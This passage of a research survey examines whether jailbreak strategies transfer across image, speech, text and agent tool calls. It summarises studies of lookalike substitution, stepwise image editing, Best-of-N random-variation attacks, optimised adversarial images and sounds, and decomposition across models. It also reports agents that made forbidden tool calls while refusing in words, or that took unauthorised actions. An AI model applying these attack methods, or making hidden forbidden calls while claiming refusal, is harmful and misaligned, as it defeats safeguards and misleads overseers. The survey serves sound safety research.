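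Visual similarity exploits the difference between what the two filters examine. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, describe it as a relation between two measures of similarity. Let $\mathcal{P}$ represent how something looks and $\mathcal{S}$ what its name means, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. An attacker who wants to replace a forbidden term $\delta$ looks for a phrase $\theta$ such that

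$$\text{Sim}(\mathcal{P}(\delta), \mathcal{P}(\theta)) \approx 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(\mathcal{S}(\delta), \mathcal{S}(\theta)) \ll 1$$

The canteen's clay sculpture meets both conditions because it looks like a chocolate cake but the words describe something else. An ordinary synonym for cake meets only the first. A euphemism also fails the second if people understand what it refers to, so the formula separates such euphemisms from descriptions of lookalikes, two strategies that surveys tend to confuse. A prompt filter that compares meanings estimates only the similarity in the second condition. Its makers could ban the innocent phrase, but as Huang and colleagues point out, that would block people who want what it literally describes.

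Nobody calculated either similarity in the experiments. The researchers explained the idea to a language model, gave it some examples, and had it choose the replacements. Several of the replacements printed in the paper are euphemisms for the same act, so the success rates apply to a mixture of visual similarity and euphemism.

On 100 prompts, the attack had an average success rate of 0.915 across six image generators, ranging from 0.72 on DALL·E 3 to 1.00 on Hunyuan and Stable Diffusion XL. In a larger test with 1,000 prompts, sexual content was the hardest type to obtain from DALL·E 3, with a success rate of 0.605. These results are dated, since OpenAI has replaced DALL·E 3 and the other generators are of a similar age.

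The figures need careful reading, even as history. A success meant that a prompt got past the system's detector, and the researchers did not report having people check that the pictures were harmful. Four rival attacks also scored 1.00 on Stable Diffusion XL, including two that produced almost unreadable prompts. When every method succeeds, the result is probably due more to a weak filter than to a strong attack. The study also did not target filters that check the finished picture.

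Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each prompt was harmful. It missed 12.2% of the original prompts and 43.8% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting made detection harder, but GPT-4o, a general language model with no special training, still recognised more than half of the rewritten prompts.

### Metaphor and idiom

A metaphor is a more elaborate euphemism that conveys the forbidden thing through a whole description. Zhang and colleagues found that metaphorical descriptions got Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and DALL·E 3 to produce forbidden images despite a range of defences. They also found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were poor at detecting these descriptions from the text alone.

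The generators in that study are older than the language models used as detectors, so the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are more informative. They suggest that screening prompts with a more capable model does not by itself solve the problem. A metaphor may have several reasonable interpretations, and the picture depends on which one the generator follows, whereas a filter that inspects the picture at least works from the actual result.

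A mismatch between words and pictures can cause harm even without an attacker. *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which people from the Global South tested image generators, reports that generators sometimes took idioms and slang literally and drew violent or gory pictures that the prompts did not call for. Unlike an attacker who hides a harmful request behind a euphemism, these users meant no harm, so filters that try to infer the user's intention would not help. The examples come from participants' comments, so they don't show how often this happens.

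Neither source reports a success rate for euphemism alone on a current generator. An experiment could measure this by requesting each picture in a forbidden set by its usual name, by a euphemism and by a description of a lookalike. The evidence so far shows that indirect language can work, but not how much more often it works than a plain request.

### Editing in steps

Decomposition has been easier to study, because a user can ask for a picture in one prompt or build it up through several edits. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared these routes using 781 descriptions of pictures that a system should not produce, with a version of each written for different tasks. In one task, the user describes the whole picture. In another, the user supplies a harmless picture and asks for one edit. The stepwise task starts with a prompt for a picture and continues with three edits. Some models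 were also given two harmless pictures to combine.

Three models judged the results, and their ratings closely matched human ratings. The table shows success rates in per cent. A dash means the researchers list no result for that task.

| Model | Single prompt | One edit | Stepwise editing | Two pictures combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 43.5 |
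| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | 53.9 | – |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | 60.2 | – |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 19.4 | 28.2 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 17.4 | 26.1 |

Stepwise editing succeeded more often than a single prompt on the two closed models, by 5 points on GPT-5 and 10 on Gemini 2.5. It succeeded less often on all eight open models with results for both tasks, including four that are not in the table. Averaging across the models would hide this difference, as it did for role framing in speech.

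The open models were not more careful. The judges gave a refusal 0, a harmless picture 1 and a harmful picture 2 or 3, which makes it possible to estimate how often a model refused. If a share $r$ of requests ends in refusal and a share $a$ in a harmful picture with an average rating of $s$, the average rating is

$$R = (1 - r - a) + as$$

so

$$r = 1 - R + a(s - 1)$$

For stepwise editing on OmniGen2, $R$ is 1.29 and $a$ is 0.174. Even if every harmful picture had the maximum rating of 3, the refusal rate $r$ would be only about 0.06. OmniGen2 therefore refused in very few cases and drew a harmless picture in at least three quarters of them, most likely because it lost track of the edits or carried them out badly. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a refusal rate between 34% and 66%, so its safeguards were active but still missed almost a third of the sequences.

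As open models get better at editing, they may well become more vulnerable to decomposition. Closed models show what this could look like, but even there, splitting a request into several steps worked only modestly more often than a single prompt, because a single prompt was already enough in many cases.

Lee and colleagues also report that systems were more vulnerable when producing pictures than when producing text. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.4% of the time when a single prompt asked for a picture and 6.2% of the time when a text prompt asked for a text answer. But the text tasks used a separate set of 1,226 forbidden results with different categories of harm, so this comparison does not hold the target constant, as the comparison among the four picture tasks does. The gap on GPT-5 is large enough to suggest a real difference, but it does not measure how far refusals carry over from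 text to pictures. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image generators.

Image editing requests are also difficult to filter because the harm can be in the uploaded picture, in the instruction or only in their combination. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested four editing systems with safe and unsafe pictures, each paired with three types of instruction. The systems consistently treated risks in text differently from risks in pictures, which the paper attributes to safeguards designed for one modality at a time. The study recorded only whether a system allowed or refused the edit and did not check the edited picture, so an allowed request may have led to a harmless result.

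### Harmful, or only similar to something harmful?

The rule forbids pictures of cake. Suppose the canteen's image generator receives one prompt for a chocolate cake and another for a clay sculpture, and draws identical pictures for both. It isn't obvious whether the second picture breaks the rule.

This problem seldom arises with text, because text can be checked by what happens when someone follows it. A recipe for "the brown birthday thing" produces a cake whatever the user calls it, while instructions for a clay sculpture of a cake don't. Most pictures can't be tested this way, because their effect comes from how they look.

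The answer depends on the purpose of the rule. A lookalike defeats a rule about appearance, such as a ban on gory pictures, because people who see the picture will not have read the prompt. But if the canteen wants to stop people from learning to bake, a picture that only looks like a cake does no harm, and neither does a recipe diagram with the wrong steps.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, similarly distinguish what a picture shows from what it allows someone to do. A diagram can guide a dangerous procedure, and a fake record can make a lie believable, even if neither is unpleasant to look at. The fake record can do harm just by looking real, but the diagram's content also has to be right.

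Zhu and colleagues wrote 669 requests for such pictures and sent them to 11 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2 refused the most, 5.38%, but the pictures it did produce also received the highest harm scores, averaging 4.93 for showing the harmful target and 4.20 for being usable on a scale from 1 to 5. The requests were openly harmful and succeeded without a lookalike. A system that does not recognise this kind of harm in an open request is unlikely to recognise it in a disguised one.

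Studies of image generators differ in what they count as harmful, often without discussing the choice. That choice determines how each study would score the clay cake.

| Study | What counted as a success for the attacker | The clay cake |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The prompt got past the detector | A success if the system delivers it |
| Zhang and colleagues | The system delivered a picture that was similar enough to the forbidden description | Probably a success |
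| *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* | The system allowed the request | A success if the system allows it |
| Lee and colleagues | Judges found the picture harmful | Depends on the judges |

The first and third definitions can count a picture as a success even if it doesn't resemble anything forbidden. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people examined 1,500 pictures that five open generators had made from unsafe prompts. They judged 89.2% of the pictures harmful for prompts about gore, but only 47.6% for sexually explicit prompts and 43.6% for prompts about harmful stereotypes. Some of the generators were versions that users had modified to avoid content restrictions, so refusals are unlikely to account for all of the difference. For explicit prompts, a study that counted every picture as a success would have reported about twice the rate that people confirmed.

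Human judges do not remove the problem entirely. A judge who has read the prompt knows that the cake is clay and may be more lenient than someone who sees only the picture, while a judge who knows which forbidden term the attacker replaced may be stricter. For lookalikes, the most informative test would show people only the picture and ask what it depicts. Researchers would also need pictures from people who really wanted a clay sculpture, to see how many a strict rule would forbid.

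The same choice arises with filters. A filter that checks only the finished picture must treat the two identical cakes alike, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the sculptor. A filter that also reads the prompt can make an exception for the sculptor, but the attacker can get the same exception by writing what the sculptor would have written. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, one image guard model recognised 43.0% of harmful pictures when it could read the prompt and 14.6% when it could not. Those prompts had a harmful aim that the guard could detect, whereas the prompt for a lookalike would count in favour of approving the picture.

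## Experiments with automated search

People wrote most of the attacks described so far, sometimes with the help of a language model. A program can also find attacks by trying many inputs and keeping the ones that work. The same search procedure may work in text, images and speech even if each attack it finds works on only one model. Experiments therefore need to test separately whether the procedure transfers and whether the attacks it finds transfer.

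### Random variation in text, images and speech

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested a simple procedure. A program makes random changes to a forbidden request, sends it to the model and has a judge model check the answer, repeating until it gets a harmful answer or runs out of attempts. The changes don't alter the request's meaning. In text, the program changes spelling and capitalization. In images, it changes the look of a picture that contains the written request, and in speech, it changes features of the recording such as pitch and background noise.

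The researchers used 159 requests and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request in text and 7,200 in the other modalities. The table shows success rates for three models. Newer models have since replaced all three. A dash means the model did not accept speech.

| Model | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

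In text, the procedure succeeded on at least half of the requests on all eight systems tested. A single plain request had worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Counting any relevant information as a success, even if it was incomplete, somewhat inflated the measured success rates. The rates also can't be used to identify the weakest modality, because the changes to text, images and audio were not equally strong.

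As a control, the researchers sent each request 500 times without changing it. In text, the success rate with random changes was 3.5 to 22 times the rate with plain repetition, depending on the model. In speech, it was roughly three times as high on GPT-4o and nearly five times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, they produced harmful answers only 30% of the time in text, 25% in images and 15% in speech. The researchers found no pattern that separated the successful prompts from the failures, and concluded that the procedure exploits randomness in the system. That seems mostly right, but a typical attempt succeeds far less often than these prompts did, so the search evidently found some that were better than average.

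Requests that needed many attempts on one text model tended to need many on another, even though the prompts themselves were unreliable. Rank correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty.

Best-of-N uses none of the four strategies. It doesn't disguise the meaning of a request, tell a story or split the request into parts, so its success in three modalities provides little evidence about whether euphemism or role framing transfers.

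### Why repetition matters

Suppose the canteen's assistant gives out the cake recipe in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. A program that can keep asking will probably get the recipe from an assistant that refuses 99.9% of the time. Repetition also raised the chance of success for the vocal and signal variations on ten audio models, where each request was tried 20 times.

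The formula also assumes that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which one attack produced the same text all 100 times. The researchers had also set the model to answer with almost no randomness, so the 100 attempts were nearly equivalent to one. The paper recommends counting how many different answers the model gave.

Judges make mistakes at random too. If a judge wrongly marks 1 harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, a model that never gives out the recipe has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every answer the judge flagged.

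### Does success follow a power law?

Hughes and colleagues found that success rates rose with the number of attempts $N$ in a regular way, close to the power law

$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. With an invented $b$ of 0.3, for example, a success rate of 20% after 1,000 attempts would grow to 45% after 10,000. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across all three modalities. A developer could use such a forecast to estimate what a much more persistent attacker would achieve.

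*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why a power law appears. This is puzzling because, for a single request with a fixed chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. The likely reason is that some requests are far harder than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed once in 100 attempts and half once in 100,000. After 1,000 attempts, the program has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests and 1% of the hard ones, or about 50% overall. After 10,000, it has reached only 55%. If every request instead had the average chance of success, about 1 in 200, the overall rate would be 99% after 1,000 attempts.

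*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) accepts that averaging over unequal requests can produce something like a power law, but disputes that the exponent is fixed. It tested up to 10,000 variations of 400 requests and tracked the share of requests that had not yet succeeded. Under a true power law, ten times as many attempts would always divide that share by the same number. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would divide the remaining share by about 1.3, compared with 100 for an exponent of 2.

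A power law fitted to a small number of attempts therefore makes a model look more resistant than it is. For two Qwen2.5 models, Biroli fitted curves to 100 variations and extrapolated to 10,000. The power law misjudged the remaining share by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge, while a formula with a drifting exponent was never off by more than a factor of about 1.2. Hughes and colleagues had seen signs of the same problem, as their forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack worked best.

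Biroli's experiments covered only five open text models, none with more than 9 billion parameters, and did not test images or speech. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal version of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do, though a check with altered characters gave similar results. On one model, a human reader agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful labels, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The exponent drifted under both judges, so the objection to a fixed power law looks sound for these models. For the larger commercial models, the original curve remains a reasonable rough guide over a tenfold increase in attempts.

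### Optimised images

Best-of-N needs only the model's answers. An attacker with a copy of the model can instead use its gradients to adjust an image's pixels until the model complies. If the image also worked on other models, an attacker could prepare it on an open model and use it against a closed one.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between more than 40 open models that read images and text (*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*). They searched for universal images, each of which makes a model answer many different forbidden requests. The search succeeded on every model they attacked, but the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model.

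An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but did not transfer to any model outside the group. The researchers found transfer only when they tested models that were almost copies of the attacked one.

| How the tested model differed from the attacked one | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Separately built model | Little or none |
| Same starting point, with extra training data | Partial |
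| Same model, trained for longer | Partial, fading with more training |
| Same starting point, trained in two stages instead of one | None |

The judge's rating of how harmful and useful the answers were rose from about 15% to 40–60% with extra training data, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image optimised against eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well on the target as on the copies. The exception was again the model trained in two stages. An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a closed commercial model.

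### Why text strings transfer better

Earlier researchers had used GCG, an attack that adds odd characters to a request, to find strings on open models that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, all now obsolete. Later work questioned how general that result was. Gupta and colleagues compared text with images more directly by optimising text strings against models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used for images. They attacked two models at a time and tried each string on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed higher on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair. Text strings therefore do not transfer reliably, but they did transfer between some models in a collection where images had almost completely failed to.

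Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. There are about $10^{104}$ possible strings of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, but about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many images available, a search can easily find one that exploits only quirks specific to the attacked models. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one.

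Gupta and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the adapter, which converts images differently in each model. To test this, they skipped the adapter and optimised the converted image directly against the language model, and the resulting attack worked on other models. That attack also had an enormous space to search, so the size of the search space can't fully explain the failure. The failure with two-stage training is also consistent with their explanation, because that training begins by adjusting only the adapter. But they studied only models with adapters, and models that process images and text together from the start may behave differently.

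### Optimised sounds

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) optimised noise to add to video soundtracks, and report that its transfer between models "remains limited". They counted an attack as successful if it made a model give a wrong answer to an ordinary question it had previously answered correctly, and did not test jailbreaks.

An early version of the paper gives success rates for one of the attacks on three models, in per cent.

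| Noise optimised on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Each noise pattern worked best on its own model, but even there it succeeded at most 10.3% of the time, so there was little success to transfer. Hussain and colleagues had much stronger attacks, including one that succeeded 96% of the time on VideoLLaMA2, but the table doesn't include them. Testing the same model on different videos better shows how specialised the noise was. The 96% attack's success rate fell to 13.8% on questions about musical performances.

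Studies disagree on how well audio jailbreaks transfer between models. According to *GRM* (2026), optimised sounds usually lose much of their effect on other models, with one partial exception. Chen, Song and colleagues found that their sounds often worked across open speech models, but none succeeded on GPT-4o's audio model in the tests where the attacker controlled the whole prompt. Transfer between speech models therefore seems to depend heavily on the attack and the models, and the evidence is too mixed to say that audio attacks transfer the way image attacks do.

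### Do newer images overturn the negative result?

*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both report images that jailbreak several models, including commercial ones. Neither paper repeats the test that Schaeffer and colleagues ran.

Li and colleagues start with a picture generated from the forbidden request, so it already relates to the request before any optimisation. In a control on MiniGPT-4, an old open model, the unaltered picture succeeded 45% of the time, the same picture with random noise 46%, and the optimised picture 60%. Most of the success therefore came from content that a person could see, as in the readable image attacks discussed earlier.

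Zhang, Hu and colleagues had partial success on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. But their method trains small classifiers on each target model's responses to jailbreak images, then uses the classifiers to guide the search. Because the method uses the target's responses to make the images, this is not artefact transfer in the strict sense.

The same paper offers stronger evidence of transfer from a rival method, which appears to use only the source model and succeeded on 66% and 75% of requests on two other open models. The comparison includes no unoptimised pictures, so some of this success may also come from visible content. The 2024 finding still holds for universal images made without information about the target, and Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that transfer was impossible. However, developers would be unwise to rely on that finding as protection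 against newer methods.

### Blocking an artefact and stopping a search

A developer who finds a harmful image can add it to a blocklist, and if the image works on only one model, the damage is limited to that model. But the attacker can run the search again and get a different image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues connected two successful images by a continuous series of others and sampled 21 points along it, all of which worked on Qwen3-VL-8B. A filter that recognises the two original images might miss the rest.

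Best-of-N gives developers even less to block, since its successful prompts have no known pattern and often fail when resent. A developer can instead reduce the chance of success per attempt or limit the number of attempts. In the canteen example, cutting the chance per attempt from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 lowers the attacker's chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts from 63% to 1%, but an attacker who makes 100,000 attempts still has a 63% chance. A limit on attempts has to be strict to help much, since 53–71% of the successes on the Claude and GPT models that Hughes and colleagues tested in text came within the first 100 attempts.

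## Experiments with chat and tool calls

An agent can break a rule without writing anything forbidden. If the canteen also forbids its assistant to order chocolate cakes, an assistant that declines to discuss cake but sends the order to the bakery has broken the rule. Most experiments on agents test whether refusals carry over from text to tool calls. Fewer test whether attack strategies that work in chat also work on agents, and an agent's failure to refuse a plain request does not show whether they do.

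### Refusing in words after making the call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields, including finance, law and drug trials. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all since replaced by newer ones. Each assistant had tools that could access fictional private records. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data and two with requests for permitted data. The study used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls and a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals in the models' final messages. It produced 17,420 usable runs.

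The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain any refusal. In about 4,500 runs, models had this reminder and received a request for forbidden data. In 219 of those runs (about 5%), they made a forbidden call and then refused in words. All six models did this at least occasionally. The mismatch was greatest for GPT-5.2 under a system prompt that encouraged tool use. It made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

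The study scored the final message, which comes after the tool calls. A model may have opened a patient's record, recognised it as private and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the call is already a violation, because the model has sent the query. That is right for a rule against access, but the model would not have broken a rule against disclosure. The 219 cases show that a refusal in the final message does not reliably indicate what the model did earlier.

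In most of the bad runs, the model did not refuse at all. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model made no forbidden call when asked for forbidden data.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
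| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The reminder helped every model, but five of the six still made forbidden calls in more than a quarter of runs. DeepSeek improved under encouragement mostly because it made fewer calls of any kind, and the researchers could not explain why.

Cartagena and Teixeira attribute Claude's lead mainly to its reluctance to use tools. Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. But a model that properly refuses a forbidden request has no reason to call a tool, so excluding runs without calls also excludes many successful refusals. Comparing how readily the models used tools for permitted requests would be more informative.

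Cartagena maintains Edictum, the open-source enforcement software that the study used to classify tool calls and, in some runs, to block them. He therefore has an interest in showing that text refusals are not enough. The pair published their code and data and scored the calls by fixed rules, so others can check the results.

The paper concludes that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls, but it compares two outputs of the same run. The researchers never tested the requests on the models without tools, so the results can't show which ones the models would have refused in ordinary chat.

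### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made that comparison on five open models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in three versions: an ordinary chat prompt, a prompt with tools available, and a prompt with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the chat answers were refusals, and fixed rules identified unsafe tool calls. Their main measure is

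$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 requests (75.3%) in chat. With tools available, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 51.9%. Under pressure, the number rose to about 190, or 65.7%.

The published figures also show how well a chat refusal predicts safe behaviour with tools. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 54.4% of all requests, or about 209. Of these, 150 were for requests it had refused in chat. The other 59 were among the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62%. The rate for refused requests was only slightly lower, at 52%. The table gives the same calculation for every model, in per cent.

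| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal | Unsafe call after a chat refusal, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 51.9 | 62 | 65.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 28.7 | 41 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 22.9 | 48 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 | 24 | 10.7 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 | 14 | 9.8 |

All five models made unsafe calls less often for requests they had refused in chat, so some of the refusal behaviour carried over. The amount that carried over varied widely between models, but not with model size. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom used its tools, even for harmless requests. Llama's figures may be too low. It made unsafe calls 28.9% of the time in the main experiment, but 45–61% of the time in the paper's later tests on samples of harmful tool prompts, before any intervention.

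The study's main weakness is that the matched prompts are not identical. The tool versions name particular tools and the chat versions do not mention any, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Chat refusals can also be ambiguous, since a model without tools that is asked to fetch a student's file may decline because it has no access to the file.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wording problem by leaving the text of each harmful request unchanged. The requests come from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents. The experiments varied only the system prompt, the available tools and an added instruction about how to respond. The table shows refusal rates, in per cent, for four of the eight open models tested.

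| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent-style system prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to make the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to its refusal rate. Making the tools visible lowered refusal rates on all eight models, even though they were told to answer in words. Telling them to make the call lowered the rates further, for a total fall of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. In the first two columns, a guard model judged the text, while the last two record whether the model called one of the harmful functions. This change of test may affect the size of the total fall, but it can't easily explain the further drop between the last two columns.

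These results suggest that wording alone doesn't explain the gap that Gupta, Saha and colleagues found. They fit the mismatch account, in which safety training covers too few of the forms that requests and answers can take. Rodríguez and colleagues also report that the models' internal states still differed between harmful and harmless requests when tools were available, so the models had not simply failed to detect the harm.

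### Tools that do no harm themselves

Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they have tools, even if the tools have nothing to do with the forbidden act. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models harmful questions about pictures, with and without tools that could examine the picture, for example by zooming in or reading its text. The final answer was text in both cases, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the model had refused.

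Every model refused harmful questions less often with tools. The share they did not refuse rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest increase. The increase was not reliably smaller in newer versions. It was 2.7 points for Kimi K2.5 and 10.4 points for its successor, Kimi K2.6.

These changes are much smaller than most of those in the experiments with harmful tools, and they need a different explanation, because the model never has to express the harm as a tool call. Takehi and colleagues suggest that the tools' results make the original request less prominent. The details revealed by zooming were not the main cause, because in one test the failure rate was almost the same when a fake zoom tool returned the whole picture (34.2%) as it was with real zooming (34.0%).

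Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls increased. This is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses may do so immediately, while one that complies keeps making tool calls. In a better test, repeating the original request and picture just before the model's final answer reduced failures, as the explanation predicts.

### What jailbreak-style pressure adds

In all these experiments, refusals failed to carry over from chat to tool calls. A test of content transfer would instead give an agent a framed request that had worked in chat and use the plain request as a control. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a 2024 experiment in which a browser agent using GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the same model had refused in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the result reflects both the tools and the new wording.

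The pressure condition used by Gupta, Saha and colleagues comes closer, because it compares two tool prompts. Pressure increased the divergence on Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, left it unchanged on Llama and Command R, and reduced it slightly on Gemma. Only Qwen's increase is large, since Mistral's is about ten requests out of 167 and Gemma's reduction is about six out of 243. On every model, most of the unsafe calls that followed a chat refusal also happened without pressure.

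This is thin evidence about role framing. Some of the pressure prompts offer a professional justification by giving the user a senior role with special access, but others use different kinds of pressure. Role-play and justification are also one of four phrasings used throughout the benchmark, including in the versions without added pressure, and the paper does not report results for each phrasing separately. The researchers did not test the pressure in chat either. We therefore can't tell whether a framing that persuades a chatbot also persuades an agent. The results do suggest that an attacker may not need role framing, since the plain tool prompt often works.

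The GAP benchmark has a similar limitation. Its scenarios include direct requests, personas and false claims of authority, but the published results combine them. One run shows why separate results would matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a persona as a jailbreak attempt and decided not to adopt it, but still requested four sensitive credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user could have them. This run would be counted in a success rate as a success for role framing, even though the model had rejected the role.

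*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a jailbreak prompt stays in an agent's history. The researchers paused eight open models partway through tasks that gave them a chance to take an unauthorised action. Each run then continued twice from the same point, once with a neutral reminder and once with a reminder to consider safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action in both continuations in 85.7% of cases, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0%.

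Those rates combine runs that kept the jailbreak prompt with an equal number, before exclusions, in which a harmless prompt replaced it, so they don't measure the effect of the jailbreak. For Qwen3-14B, 651 of about 760 cases were unsafe. Even if every case with the jailbreak was unsafe, about 270 of the unsafe cases must have come from runs with the harmless prompt, which is more than 70% of those runs. The model usually took the unauthorised action without any jailbreak, so most of the problem was again a failure to refuse.

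### Splitting questions in chat

The evidence on decomposition is clearer, partly because researchers had already studied it in chat. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker with two models, a capable one that tends to refuse harmful requests and a weaker one that is more likely to comply. The attacker uses the capable model for the difficult, harmless part of a task and the weaker model for the easy, harmful part.

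In one experiment, the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 42.7% of 300 tasks, as judged by GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone managed at most 3.3%. All these models are now obsolete. Combining models helped less with Mistral 7B, which succeeded on 24.3% of tasks alone and 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus.

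When Claude 3 Opus had to do both parts, its success rate stayed at zero because it refused the part that was still openly harmful. This attack therefore only partly fits the definition of decomposition, in which every part looks harmless. The same pattern appeared with images, where DALL·E 3 drew a harmless scene and an older version of Stable Diffusion edited it into an explicit one. The pair succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time on three kinds of scene, while neither generator exceeded 12% on its own. The strategy thus worked in both text and image generation within one study, although the tasks were different.

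Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested a purer form, in which an attacking model asks a larger model a series of innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. No single answer has to be forbidden, so an ordinary attack success rate would miss the harm. The researchers instead used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry and measured how much more confident the attacking model became in the right answer. If its confidence rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the leaked information is

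$$p_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

A rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, scores only 0.02 because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

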